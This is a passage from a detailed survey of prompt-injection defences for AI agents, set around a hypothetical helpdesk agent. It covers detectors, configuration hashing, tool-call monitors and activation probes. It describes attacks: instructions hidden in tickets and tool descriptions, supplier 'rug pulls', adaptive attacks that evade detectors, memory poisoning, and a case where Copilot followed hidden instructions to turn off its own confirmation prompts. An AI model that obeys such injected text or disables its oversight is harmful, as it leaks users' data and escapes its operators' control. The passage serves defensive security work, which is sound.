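The researchers also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, with 0.8 billion parameters. By the same calculation, it caught about 98% of attacks on HTML pages at a false-positive rate of 1.35%. When it read the pages as Markdown, a plain-text format, the false-positive rate rose to 7.4%. Liu's warning about familiar test data applies here, because the researchers trained the detector on other pairs from the same collection. Several of them also work at Perplexity, which sells a browser agent.

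The benchmark probably overstates how well every detector works because of how the researchers collected the injections. They considered a page only if the agent's existing classifier or one of 25 text patterns had flagged it. Three language models then voted twice each on whether the page contained an injection, and the researchers kept it if at least four of the six votes were yes. The benchmark therefore excludes injections that resembled ordinary text closely enough to evade all of these checks.

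The study supports using a separate judge, because some models that recognised an injection when asked to look for one still followed it while carrying out a task. But the judge also reads the attacker's text. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, points out that a judge that follows instructions can itself become a target, a weakness that ordinary classifiers don't share.

A second model can also remove instructions from a tool result instead of flagging them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests this method on AgentDojo, where fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. On the banking and Slack tasks, the method took 3,348 seconds to get through one group of attacks, compared with 8,417 for CaMeL, a defence that enforces security policies. For monitoring, the operator would also have to save the removed text to keep evidence of the attempt.

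### Schema checks and source labels

Some checks don't require software to interpret language. A schema states what a tool result should contain, such as an order number, a true-or-false field for whether the refund has gone out, and a product name of at most 80 characters. Zhang and colleagues would flag unexpected fields, wrong data types and oversized strings. A sentence in the true-or-false field would fail, and a length limit might well have caught the instructions that Liu appended to product names. The check reduces the number of fields an attacker can use, but it can't protect the body of a ticket, where customers have to write free text and an instruction is therefore valid under the schema.

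Source labels record where each piece of text came from and who could have written it. Natanzi and Tang list them among the defences against outside content, along with allowlists of approved sources. The helpdesk could label its refund policy as staff text and every ticket as outside text, then apply a strict filter only to the tickets. It couldn't exclude tickets by source, because the agent's job is to read them.

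The application has to attach these labels itself, since an attacker can write "approved by staff" in a ticket. It also has to preserve them. If the agent summarises a ticket and stores the summary as a note, the note should keep the label for outside text, or the agent may treat the attacker's words as the company's own in a later request.

Liu reports results for Sheltron, a detector that accepts a source label with each text. At the detector's standard threshold, labelling text as a tool result instead of using a generic label reduced false alarms on harmless results from 28.6% to 10.6% in AgentDojo and from 85.6% to 4.4% in τ-bench. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the specific label slightly improved detection in τ-bench but reduced it from 30.3% to 20.1% in AgentDojo. The label shifted the detector's scores but didn't consistently help it separate attacks from harmless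 text.

### Legitimate text that contains instructions

A customer who receives an email asking them to confirm their card number on a website might forward it to the helpdesk to ask whether it is real. The ticket then contains a malicious instruction, although the customer has done nothing wrong. Ordinary tickets contain instructions too, such as requests for cancellations, refunds and changes of address. Zhang and colleagues propose raising an alarm when a tool result changes from data to instructions, which makes sense for a stock database but would flag a large share of helpdesk tickets. They acknowledge that a legitimate instruction can look exactly like a malicious one.

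Some detectors react to individual words. NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". Adding a detector that also matches approximate wordings raised prompt-shield's false-positive rate on this set from 0.9% to 3.8%. With it, prompt-shield also caught many more attacks in another test set, so an operator might still accept the extra false positives.

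False alarms can also come from an unfamiliar format. PIGuard's developers designed it to avoid overreacting to suspicious words, yet it gave the maximum score, 1.00, to a tool result that only reported a password update. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo results, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the standard threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate barely changed. An operator can try this kind of fix without retraining the detector, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

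Chen and colleagues address the problem in training. An attacked page and its clean copy contain the same buttons, help text and other harmless instructions, so a detector can't tell them apart by the mere presence of instructions. If $f(x)$ is the detector's raw score for a page, $x^+$ the attacked page and $x^-$ its clean copy, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^+),1) + \mathrm{BCE}(f(x^-),0)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Softplus}\big(m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)\big).$$

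Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes giving a low probability to the correct label. The last term is small if the attacked page scores higher than its copy by clearly more than a margin $m$, and grows as the gap shrinks or reverses. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. A helpdesk could build similar pairs from its own tickets, including some that quote phishing emails.

An alarm could also switch off the agent's web-request tool instead of blocking the ticket. The agent could still answer the customer's question about the email, so a false alarm would do little harm, and a correct one would still prevent the theft. This doesn't work for tickets that the agent can resolve only by using the tool.

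### Harmful requests worded like ordinary business

Biswas tested three detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2, on injections without alarming words. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless direct prompts and kept it fixed for other kinds of text. One test placed 150 instructions in emails and tables. These instructions, such as to translate the answer or write it in code, change the model's behaviour without mentioning anything harmful.

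All three detectors were weak at spotting these instructions, missing between 1% and 97% of attacks depending on the test. They gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of 0.01 or less, so an operator couldn't solve the problem by having a person review borderline scores. Biswas also ran the injections against two small open models with no other defence, and the missed ones worked about as often as the ones the detectors caught.

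Calibration error, a standard measure of the gap between a detector's predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, can hide this weakness. For one version of Prompt Guard 2, it was 0.06 over all texts but 0.91 over the attacks alone. The overall error was low because harmless texts, which the detector scored correctly, greatly outnumbered attacks.

Design partly explains these results. Chennabasappa and colleagues say that Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit jailbreak techniques, so a plain request to translate something is outside its scope. But Liu found a similar gap in a wider group of detectors. Of the BIPIA attacks that asked for an unrelated, harmless task, PIGuard caught 93%, the next best approach caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%.

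Training on realistic tool results should help, as it apparently did for Horizon-Labs. *Beyond Pattern Matching* includes a small test close to the helpdesk's situation, with 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. A detector of abrupt changes in writing style, which had scored perfectly on the author's earlier synthetic test, caught none of the 30. Based on the reported scores, a combination of that detector, approximate matching and rules caught 22 and raised two false alarms among the 20 harmless documents.

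Better training can't resolve every case. A ticket might read, "Please send my account record to my accountant at this address." The same words may be a legitimate request if the customer wrote them about their own account, but they are theft if a stranger wrote them about someone else's. When the agent tries to send the record, the application can check who sent the ticket, whose record it concerns and whether the customer has approved the address, but a detector given only the text can't.

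### Attackers who adapt

The results so far come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can change the text after a failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and found that attackers who adapted to each one could defeat it. Liu therefore describes the detection rates in *Passing the Test You Trained On* as upper bounds.

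Work since then mostly supports the objection. In a preliminary test in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, the approximate-matching detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before an adaptive attacker revised them and none afterwards. Chen and colleagues started from injections that succeeded on only a few percent of tasks and revised them using feedback from the target agent. The average success rate across agents reached 78.8%, and the highest was 95.4%. This experiment measured whether agents obeyed the revised text but didn't test how many of the revisions a separate detector would have caught.

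Combining detectors may help. In another test of prompt-shield, an attacker revised attacks to evade the style detector, which had caught all the originals but caught none of the revised versions. The full set of detectors still caught all 20 revised attacks, and it caught 14 without its trained classifier. The test shows that the detectors have different weaknesses, but an attacker who targeted all of them at once might do better.

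An attacker also has less to work with against a monitored system than in these experiments. Chen and colleagues' software could examine each failed run and reset the system to its earlier state. Someone sending tickets to a helpdesk sees at most the reply, and each failure can leave a record. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for repeated slight variations on requests the system has already refused. Prompt-shield has a tracker for this. In its test, after ten texts from one source had each scored just below the alarm threshold, the system blocked a later text that it would otherwise have let through. The test confirms that the tracker works as intended, but not that it stops real attackers, who could use several accounts or practise on their own copy of a public detector.

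## The case for checking configurations

A malicious ticket that gets past every text filter usually influences one request, while a change to the agent's configuration influences every request until someone fixes it. If the helpdesk writes 10,000 replies a day and nobody notices a malicious sentence in a tool description for three days, the agent will have read it while writing about 30,000 replies.

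Checking a file is also easier than judging text, because the operator can determine exactly whether the file differs from the version the company approved, while a text filter can only estimate whether a ticket is malicious. Rewording an injected instruction doesn't help the attacker avoid this check, since any wording would still change the file.

### The inventory

The company first lists everything that shapes the agent's behaviour across requests, along with who can change it. For the helpdesk agent, the list might look like this:

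| Component | What the company records at approval | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text | Company staff |
| Tool descriptions | Name, description and the schema for the arguments | The tool's supplier |
| Tool connections | The server's address, or the command and package version that start a local tool | The supplier, or anyone who can edit the settings |
| Rules files and add-ons | The full text and any scripts | Staff and outside authors |
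| Permissions | Which tools the agent may run, and which need confirmation | Staff, or the agent itself if it can write to its settings |
| Stored memory | Each entry and its source | The agent, based on what it reads |
| Model version | The provider's version name | The provider |

For each component except the model, the company stores the approved text, a cryptographic hash of it (a short code computed from the text) and the name of the person who approved it. Every time the application loads a component, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. It doesn't need to compare whole files because nobody knows a practical way to write two different texts with the same hash, at least for current standards such as SHA-256. If the hashes match, the agent starts as usual. Otherwise, the application holds the new version, shows a reviewer the difference, and either stops or goes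 back to the approved copy. A company that rents its model can't hash it, so it can only record the version name and use test questions to look for undisclosed changes.

The software has to prepare the text the same way each time it computes a hash. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a check that produced 34 false reports of a change out of 781 because only one of two programs removed surrounding whitespace before hashing.

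### A supplier alters a tool description

Suppose the helpdesk's customer-record search comes from an outside supplier through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to tools. The application asks the supplier's server for a list of tools and puts their descriptions into the model's context. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), agent frameworks forward this text to the model without validating it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that current applications don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. This allows an attack it calls a rug pull, in which a server turns malicious after gaining trust.

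In January, the company approves a description which explains that the tool finds a customer's record from an order number. In March, someone with access to the supplier's server adds a sentence telling the agent to send each record it finds to a certain web address for quality checks. The agent can send web requests, so it could obey on every ticket that needs a search. A filter on tickets would find nothing, because the tickets are harmless. The configuration check would go as follows:

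1. The application requests the tool list and receives the March description.
2. It computes a hash over the name, the description and the whole schema. The schema matters because an attacker can also put instructions in the descriptions of individual arguments.
3. The hash doesn't match January's, so the application withholds the new description from the model and raises an alarm.
4. A reviewer sees the one added sentence and asks the supplier why a search tool needs the agent to send records elsewhere.
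5. Until the supplier answers, the application gives the model the January description or switches the tool off.

The company can roll back the text its own model reads, but not the supplier's server. If the supplier has also changed how the tool works, for instance by renaming an argument, calls based on the January description may fail, and switching the tool off would be better.

A yearly audit wouldn't be a good substitute for checking at every load. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address. Among those that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Many had only rewritten their descriptions, but 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan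 thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software provides a way to distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so the helpdesk couldn't look up its supplier's January description there and has to keep its own copy.

The number of alarms should be manageable. Bharti tracked the same registry for 89 days and counted about two description changes a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a company using 20 servers would get an alarm roughly every 25 days. A ticket filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 100 false alarms a day if it checked 10,000 harmless tickets daily. The comparison is rough, because Bharti measured the registry's summaries of at most 100 characters, and the longer descriptions that models read may change more often. Alarms would also be spread unevenly across servers, since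 three quarters of those Bharti observed for long enough never changed and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

Hashing takes so little compute that a company can compare every server's description, not just those of the servers that change often. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next.

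### Cursor: an approval that covered only the name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A project can include a file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and a command for Cursor to run on the developer's computer. Cursor asked developers to approve each entry the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) report in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor attached this approval to the entry's name and never checked whether the command had changed.

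An attacker who could write to a shared project could therefore add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. The new command ran every time the colleague opened the project, with no new request for approval. The CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists versions 1.2.4 and below as vulnerable. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on July 29.

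A configuration check would have stopped the attack by showing the replaced command before it ran. The fix works much like such a check, since even an added space now triggers a new approval request. Comparing outputs with a baseline would not have revealed the attack, because the command ran when the project opened, whether or not the developer asked the model a question. The attack wasn't a prompt injection, since it didn't need to fool a model, but the same file also determines which tools the agent has.

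The approved hashes should be stored outside the shared project, because an attacker who can write to the project could also edit any hashes kept there. Check Point's companion post, *CVE-2025-54136*, advises teams to review configuration files as carefully as source code and to limit who can change them.

### GitHub Copilot: an agent that could edit its own settings

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that can work as an agent inside the editor VS Code. In 2025 it could create and change project files without asking the user, and it saved the changes immediately. One of those files contained Copilot's own settings, including an experimental option that turned off all requests for confirmation.

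The finder's account, Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, demonstrates an attack that starts with instructions hidden in a source code file. Copilot followed them, switched the option on and ran a command on the developer's computer. The instructions could also have arrived in a web page or a tool result. The finder reported the flaw on June 29, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August updates. Microsoft's catalogue entry, the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10. The entry lists Visual Studio 2022 as the affected product, although the demonstration used VS Code, a different editor.

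A check that ran only when the project opened would have missed this attack, because the agent changed the settings later and the change took effect at once. The check would have to run whenever the file changed, and hold the new settings until a person approved them. That person would have seen a single line, added by the agent, that disabled confirmations. Denying the agent write access to its settings would be simpler and probably safer. Embrace The Red points out that the same problem affects other files, including lists of MCP servers and the settings of other agents that work on the project.

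Comparing Copilot's outputs with a baseline would have been a poor defence, because the command could run before Copilot finished its answer, and the attacker could tell Copilot to complete the developer's task normally afterwards.

The Cursor and Copilot cases are demonstrations by security researchers, not known attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of either flaw when it assessed them in August 2025.

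### Grok: an unauthorised change that the public noticed

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok answered the question and then went on at length about attacks on white farmers. The behaviour lasted a few hours.

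In an explanation reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that Grok's prompt on X had been modified without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and circumvented its review process for prompts. According to Newsday's (2025) account of xAI's statement, an employee made the change. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

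If xAI's account is accurate, an insider made this change, so it was not an injection from outside. Natanzi and Tang treat insiders as a separate kind of attacker and recommend approval workflows, audit logs and separation of duties. xAI had an approval process, but the change bypassed it. A hash comparison in the live service could still have caught the change, because the loaded prompt would have stopped matching the approved one at 3:15 a.m. A reviewer comparing the two versions would then have seen the new political instruction. This works only if someone who can change the prompt can't also change the approved hash.

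In this case, unlike the other two, comparing outputs with a baseline would probably also have worked. VentureBeat reports that the political passages appeared in nearly every thread, so a few fixed questions about baseball or software should have revealed them quickly. Members of the public, who couldn't see the prompt at the time, noticed the problem from the answers alone. xAI promised both stricter controls on prompt changes and a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

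xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic answers, the developer Simon Willison noticed that a line blamed for them was missing from the published history. He criticised xAI for updating the public copy by hand. Checking the live prompt against that copy would have been unreliable, because the two could differ even when nobody had done anything wrong. The software that deploys a prompt should therefore take it directly from the approved copy.

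NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt after the July answers. If xAI had approved that directive, a hash check would have passed it, and only the answers would have revealed the mistake.

### Content that was malicious from the start

A matching hash shows that a text is the same as the approved one, but the approved text may be malicious. This is a practical problem for skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that people download to extend a coding agent. Skills usually run with all of the user's privileges.

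For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. Pattern rules and a language model flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two of the researchers reviewed the 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, about 1 in 630 of the skills collected. A single actor had produced 54% of the malicious skills.

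The true number is probably higher. The researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that the first stage passed, and they limited each run to 60 seconds, so they could have missed skills whose malicious behavior started later. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Hashing would not have helped a user who had already approved one, since the check would have kept confirming that the malicious skill was unchanged.

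A registry's own scan isn't sufficient either. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 malicious skills across seven registries after manual review, including 262 from three registries that claimed to run security checks. The platforms hadn't confirmed the findings at the time of the paper.

Openly malicious tool descriptions seem to be much rarer. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 MCP servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 0.03%. But the scanner looked for fixed patterns, such as orders to conceal actions from the user, so it would probably have missed the sentence about quality checks in the helpdesk example.

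### What reviewing the meaning of a change adds

A hash check can only detect that the supplier's description has changed. Someone still has to decide whether the new sentence is acceptable, which is the same kind of judgement that is difficult for text filters. It is easier here because the reviewer has only a few changed words to read and knows what the tool is for.

Tool descriptions are supposed to contain instructions, so the reviewer can check more narrowly whether the new text explains this tool or tells the agent what to do with other tools and data. The helpdesk's added sentence does the latter. A classifier or a second language model could read the changed lines first, but a person should approve anything that gives the agent a new action or a new destination for data.

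Reading a component may not be enough if it includes code. In the study by Liu and colleagues, about 1 in 27 flagged skills was confirmed as malicious, but after the test runs the figure rose to about 1 in 5. The helpdesk could do the same by running a changed tool in an isolated copy of the system with invented customer records and checking whether the agent tries to send any of them out.

An attacker can also spread a change over several updates that each look minor. *MCP-38* lists this as a form of rug pull. The reviewer should therefore compare the new version with both the latest approved version and the one from the last full review, much as an operator keeps a frozen copy of an output baseline.

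Reviewers who have to approve every added space may start approving changes without reading them. The software could accept a few harmless formatting changes automatically, but it needs to display invisible characters, because what looks to a person like an added space may contain text that the model can read.

### Stored memory and retrieved documents

Some agents save notes, such as a customer's preferred language, for later requests. An injection saved in these notes can affect requests after the one that introduced it. Suppose an injection in a ticket causes the helpdesk agent to save a note that every refund requires sending a copy of the customer's record to an outside address. Staff close the ticket, but the application adds the note to every later refund request. The attacker has changed the configuration without access to the company's files or the supplier's server. If the agent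 shares one memory across customers, a ticket from one customer can affect all the others.

The company can extend each note's source label to identify the request and the text it came from. If the company later discovers the malicious ticket, it can use these labels to find and delete every note based on it. Notes based on outside text could stay inactive until a member of staff approves them, or apply only to the customer who supplied the text. Hashing each note would also reveal later edits. A single hash for the whole memory would be useless, because it would change with every legitimate note.

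The company needs to divide documents for retrieval in a similar way. The refund policy changes rarely and has a known owner, so the company can require approval for each new version. A collection that takes in new web pages or tickets every hour has no approved version, so the company has to judge each new document by its content and source.

### Tools that change behind the same description

The supplier could change the tool's code without changing its description, so that the search returned false records or sent each order number to a third party. The hash of the description would still match. If the tool runs on the company's own machines, the company can also hash the software package. Kraishan recommends this, as well as recording each remote server's host and alerting the user if it changes. Neither measure detects new code on the same remote host.

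*ProbeID* (2026) addresses this by recording a tool's responses to test calls at approval and comparing later responses with them. In an experiment with tools that turned malicious after approval, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7% over 16 tasks.

Legitimate tools can also give different responses from one day to the next. In all ten comparisons over 77 days, the responses of a weather tool that reported current conditions differed from the reference by the maximum the measure allowed. A file tool's response changed because of something on the researchers' machine. The check also needs enough test calls to establish how much a tool normally varies. In one test, it accepted four of seven changed tools. Three of those four had only one recorded call, which made the permitted difference so wide that no response could have failed.

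Even with many test calls, the company would learn only what the tool returns. If the helpdesk's supplier returned the correct record but secretly kept a copy for someone else, the tool's description and response would both match their approved versions, and the copying would happen on machines the company can't inspect.

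## The case for watching actions and internal states

To steal a customer's record, an attacker has to make the agent do something with it, such as send it in a web request, as in the refund case. A monitor that inspects the call before the application executes it only has to check whether this agent may send this record to this address, not whether the ticket was malicious. Sending the record is forbidden even if the ticket was innocent and the model made a mistake.

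Tool calls are easier to check than text because an attacker can word an instruction in many ways, but the helpdesk agent has only three tools, and every call has a tool name and named arguments. Checking calls also covers instructions that came through an unmonitored route, such as a supplier's tool description. It doesn't cover harm that needs no tool call. If a ticket leads the agent to give the support worker false information, every call may look normal.

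### Fixed rules for tools, destinations and data

The simplest check is ordinary code between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each call. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, describes such a check in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. It compares each proposed action with the agent's identity, the target, the environment, the sensitivity of the data and the current authorisation. The agent never holds unrestricted credentials, so it has no way around the check. The helpdesk company might write three rules:

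| Rule | What the application compares | Result for the refund ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The tool's name with a list of approved tools | Allows every call, since the agent may use all three tools |
| Destinations | The address with a list containing the company's own site and two parcel carriers | Refuses the web request |
| Data | The owner of the record with the sender of the ticket | Refuses the search if the record belongs to someone else |

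The destination rule is an example of default-deny, in which the application refuses anything no rule allows. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, call default-deny for tool calls the most critical pattern in agent security. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, which summarises their guidance, also recommends limiting a database query to what the user may see before any result reaches the model. The data rule should work this way.

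Fixed rules can't detect when a call is made for the wrong purpose. Suppose the company adds a tool for refunds of up to £50, and a ticket leads the agent to refund an order that arrived on time. The tool, the amount and the customer's account would all satisfy the rules.

### Comparing each call with the user's request

A language model can check whether a tool call and its result fit what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a guardrail that checks the call before the tool runs and the result afterward. If someone asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money, the first check stops the transfer. The second would flag a weather report that contained the user's bank balance. Each check produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the score that triggers an alarm.

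For the refund ticket, the guardrail should allow the record search and stop the web request. It should also catch a £50 refund if the worker asked only for information.

OpenAI tested the guardrail on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, it caught 98.6% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, with a median delay of about 1.5 seconds per check. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano caught none at that false-positive rate, despite an AUROC of 0.943. The published examples are easy to detect. In one, an agent looks up bank accounts while scheduling a meeting. A real attacker would probably choose an action closer to the user's task, and the guardrail is designed to allow related actions that help accomplish the goal.

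An attack can also change the target of a legitimate tool call, for example by redirecting a refund to the attacker's account. *AttriGuard* (2026) addresses this by comparing each proposed call with the actions of a second, "shadow" agent. In one of its examples, the user asked the agent to visit one site, and the check blocked a visit to another. The judge that makes the comparison is instructed to treat anything the shadow agent did as safe, so an attack that changed both agents' actions in the same way would go undetected.

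In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner lists the calls the task should need. It sees only the user's request and the tool definitions, so it never reads the attacker's text. The software blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the call fits the request, partly by reading the agent's reasoning for it. The agent has read the attacker's text by then, so its reasoning may repeat the attacker's excuse for the call.

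Any comparison with the user's request works less well when the request is vague. If a helpdesk worker writes "Deal with this ticket", the task is described only in the ticket. A planner that hasn't read the ticket can't know the order number, so almost every record search would go to the language model for a decision. If the customer asks for a new delivery address, a strict check would block the change because the worker's request doesn't mention it. A loose check would allow the change, but might also allow one that an attacker had asked for. The helpdesk could reduce the problem by having workers choose a specific task, such as "explain refund status", before the agent starts.

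### Reviewing whole sequences of actions

Some attacks consist of calls that each look acceptable. Suppose one person opens 40 tickets in a week, and each leads the agent to look up a different customer. Each search looks ordinary when checked alone, but a reviewer who looks at all 40 together can notice that the same person caused them.

*Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a detector that reads an agent's whole record in order. A cheap model screens the records, and a stronger model reviews those it flags, with added context such as the user's role and authorisation. The detector mainly looks for people who misuse agents for hacking, so its results are only indirect evidence about prompt injection. Of 610 flagged sessions that the company reviewed, 21 were confirmed detections, 561 were authorised engineering or security work, and the rest needed more evidence.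 Security staff often do things that resemble an attack, and their authorisation was usually a better guide than their actions to whether a session was misuse.

The flag rate can still be low. Snowflake reports that in production it reviews about 18,000 sequences a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which is at most 36. In a trial on about 12,000 sequences from ordinary engineering staff, it flagged three people. One case was a real incident in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. The company doesn't report how many dangerous sequences the production system misses.

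Once someone has found a suspicious call, reviewing the sequence of calls can also establish what happened. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. A malicious instruction on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's access key and later clear its own memory. Between those two steps, the agent continues the upload, so the log mixes harmful and legitimate calls. If an auditor notices only the cleared memory, the important task is to find the key and revoke it.

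AgentTracer starts from a suspicious tool call and works back to the user request that preceded it. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each call to the information that prompted it. It then looks for calls that used an unauthorised action, changed the target or broke a constraint in the request, and traces them to the text that started them. Yao and colleagues tested the method on logs of successful attacks mixed with 9,000 harmless tool calls, and in 94.17% of cases it found where the injection had entered. For the refund ticket, it would start from the web request and should lead back to the call that read the ticket. But the method needs records of the agent's reasoning, which a company may not have, and someone has to find the first suspicious call by other means.

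A review after the run can't stop the theft. The helpdesk could instead review the sequence of actions so far whenever the agent is about to send data outside the company, and review everything else after the run.

### Baselines of agent behaviour

An operator can build a baseline from the agent's past actions as well as its past answers. The baseline might record which tools the agent uses, in what order and how often, and which addresses it contacts. It should be specific to the task. Suppose the helpdesk agent handles 300,000 tickets in a month and follows a record search with a web request in 60,000 of them, mostly to track parcels. That sequence is ordinary across all tickets. But if it appeared in only 45 of the month's 90,000 refund tickets, it is rare enough among them to be worth investigating.

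Many companies find such baselines hard to build. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) reports a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring. Nearly half the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. The survey covered 525 professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*. One respondent had trouble with an agent that ran for 30 seconds on a virtual machine. An agent created for a single job has no history of its own, so the operator has to use records of similar jobs.

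In September 2026 guidance, Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to start with the highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running while the data accumulates. Rittenhouse and Johnson also propose measuring exposure in minutes, from when a weakness becomes exploitable until controls contain it, but collecting 30 days of data takes 43,200 minutes.

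A month of data also may not include a holiday rush or product recall, and a new tool or model can make much of it obsolete. AWS's *Agentic security*, a post about the same guidance, recommends "living baselines" that adapt as the agent changes. As with output baselines, data from an attack can become part of these baselines, so the operator needs a frozen copy here as well.

Fixed rules work from the first day. During the first month, the helpdesk could refuse web requests to unlisted addresses and require approval for the rest, then relax that requirement once it knows what normal traffic looks like.

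### Monitoring the model's internal states

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Meta's Llama 3 8B. An activation probe reads one of these lists, usually at the last token before the model begins its reply. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability:

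$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ from examples with and without injections. The model already computes $\mathbf{h}$, so the probe adds almost no computation. But an ordinary API doesn't return hidden states, so a company that uses a model through one can't run a probe itself. Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

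A layerwise fingerprint uses every layer and needs no examples of attacks. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer on normal text and jump when an instruction redirects the model. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, the change and its unusualness are

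$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell+1} - \mathbf{h}_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell - \boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}_\ell} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell$ and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry on clean examples. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to entries that normally vary little. The method then puts the layers' scores on a common scale, as a list $\mathbf{z}$ with clean average $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$, and combines them:

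$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{z} - \bar{\mathbf{z}})^\top \mathbf{P}\,(\mathbf{z} - \bar{\mathbf{z}})}.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{P}$ accounts for layers that normally vary together. If $D$ exceeds a threshold set on clean examples, the software stops the model before it writes anything. For the refund ticket, that could happen in step 2, when the ticket first enters the model.

Min and colleagues tested the method on 100 email tasks and 100 coding questions from BIPIA. Each had a clean version, one with an unrelated task inserted and one with malicious code inserted.

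| Model | False positives (email / coding) | Unrelated task, both settings | Malicious code in emails | Malicious code in coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15% / 17% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% / 13% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% / 14% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15% / 19% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The monitor changed throughput by less than 0.1% on the two models on which the researchers measured it. The false-positive rate is a much bigger problem. It was 13% to 19%, above the researchers' target of 10%, and would produce 1,300 to 1,900 false alarms a day on 10,000 harmless tickets.

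The perfect detection rates may partly reflect how out of place the inserted text was. Code stands out in an email but not in a coding question, where detection by the three smaller models fell. The study didn't insert harmless text that looked equally out of place, so it's unclear how much the method responds to instructions rather than to anything unusual. The clean examples must also come from the same kind of work, because a generic set didn't transfer to emails or coding questions. The study also didn't test injections adapted to evade the monitor.

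### What injection probes learn

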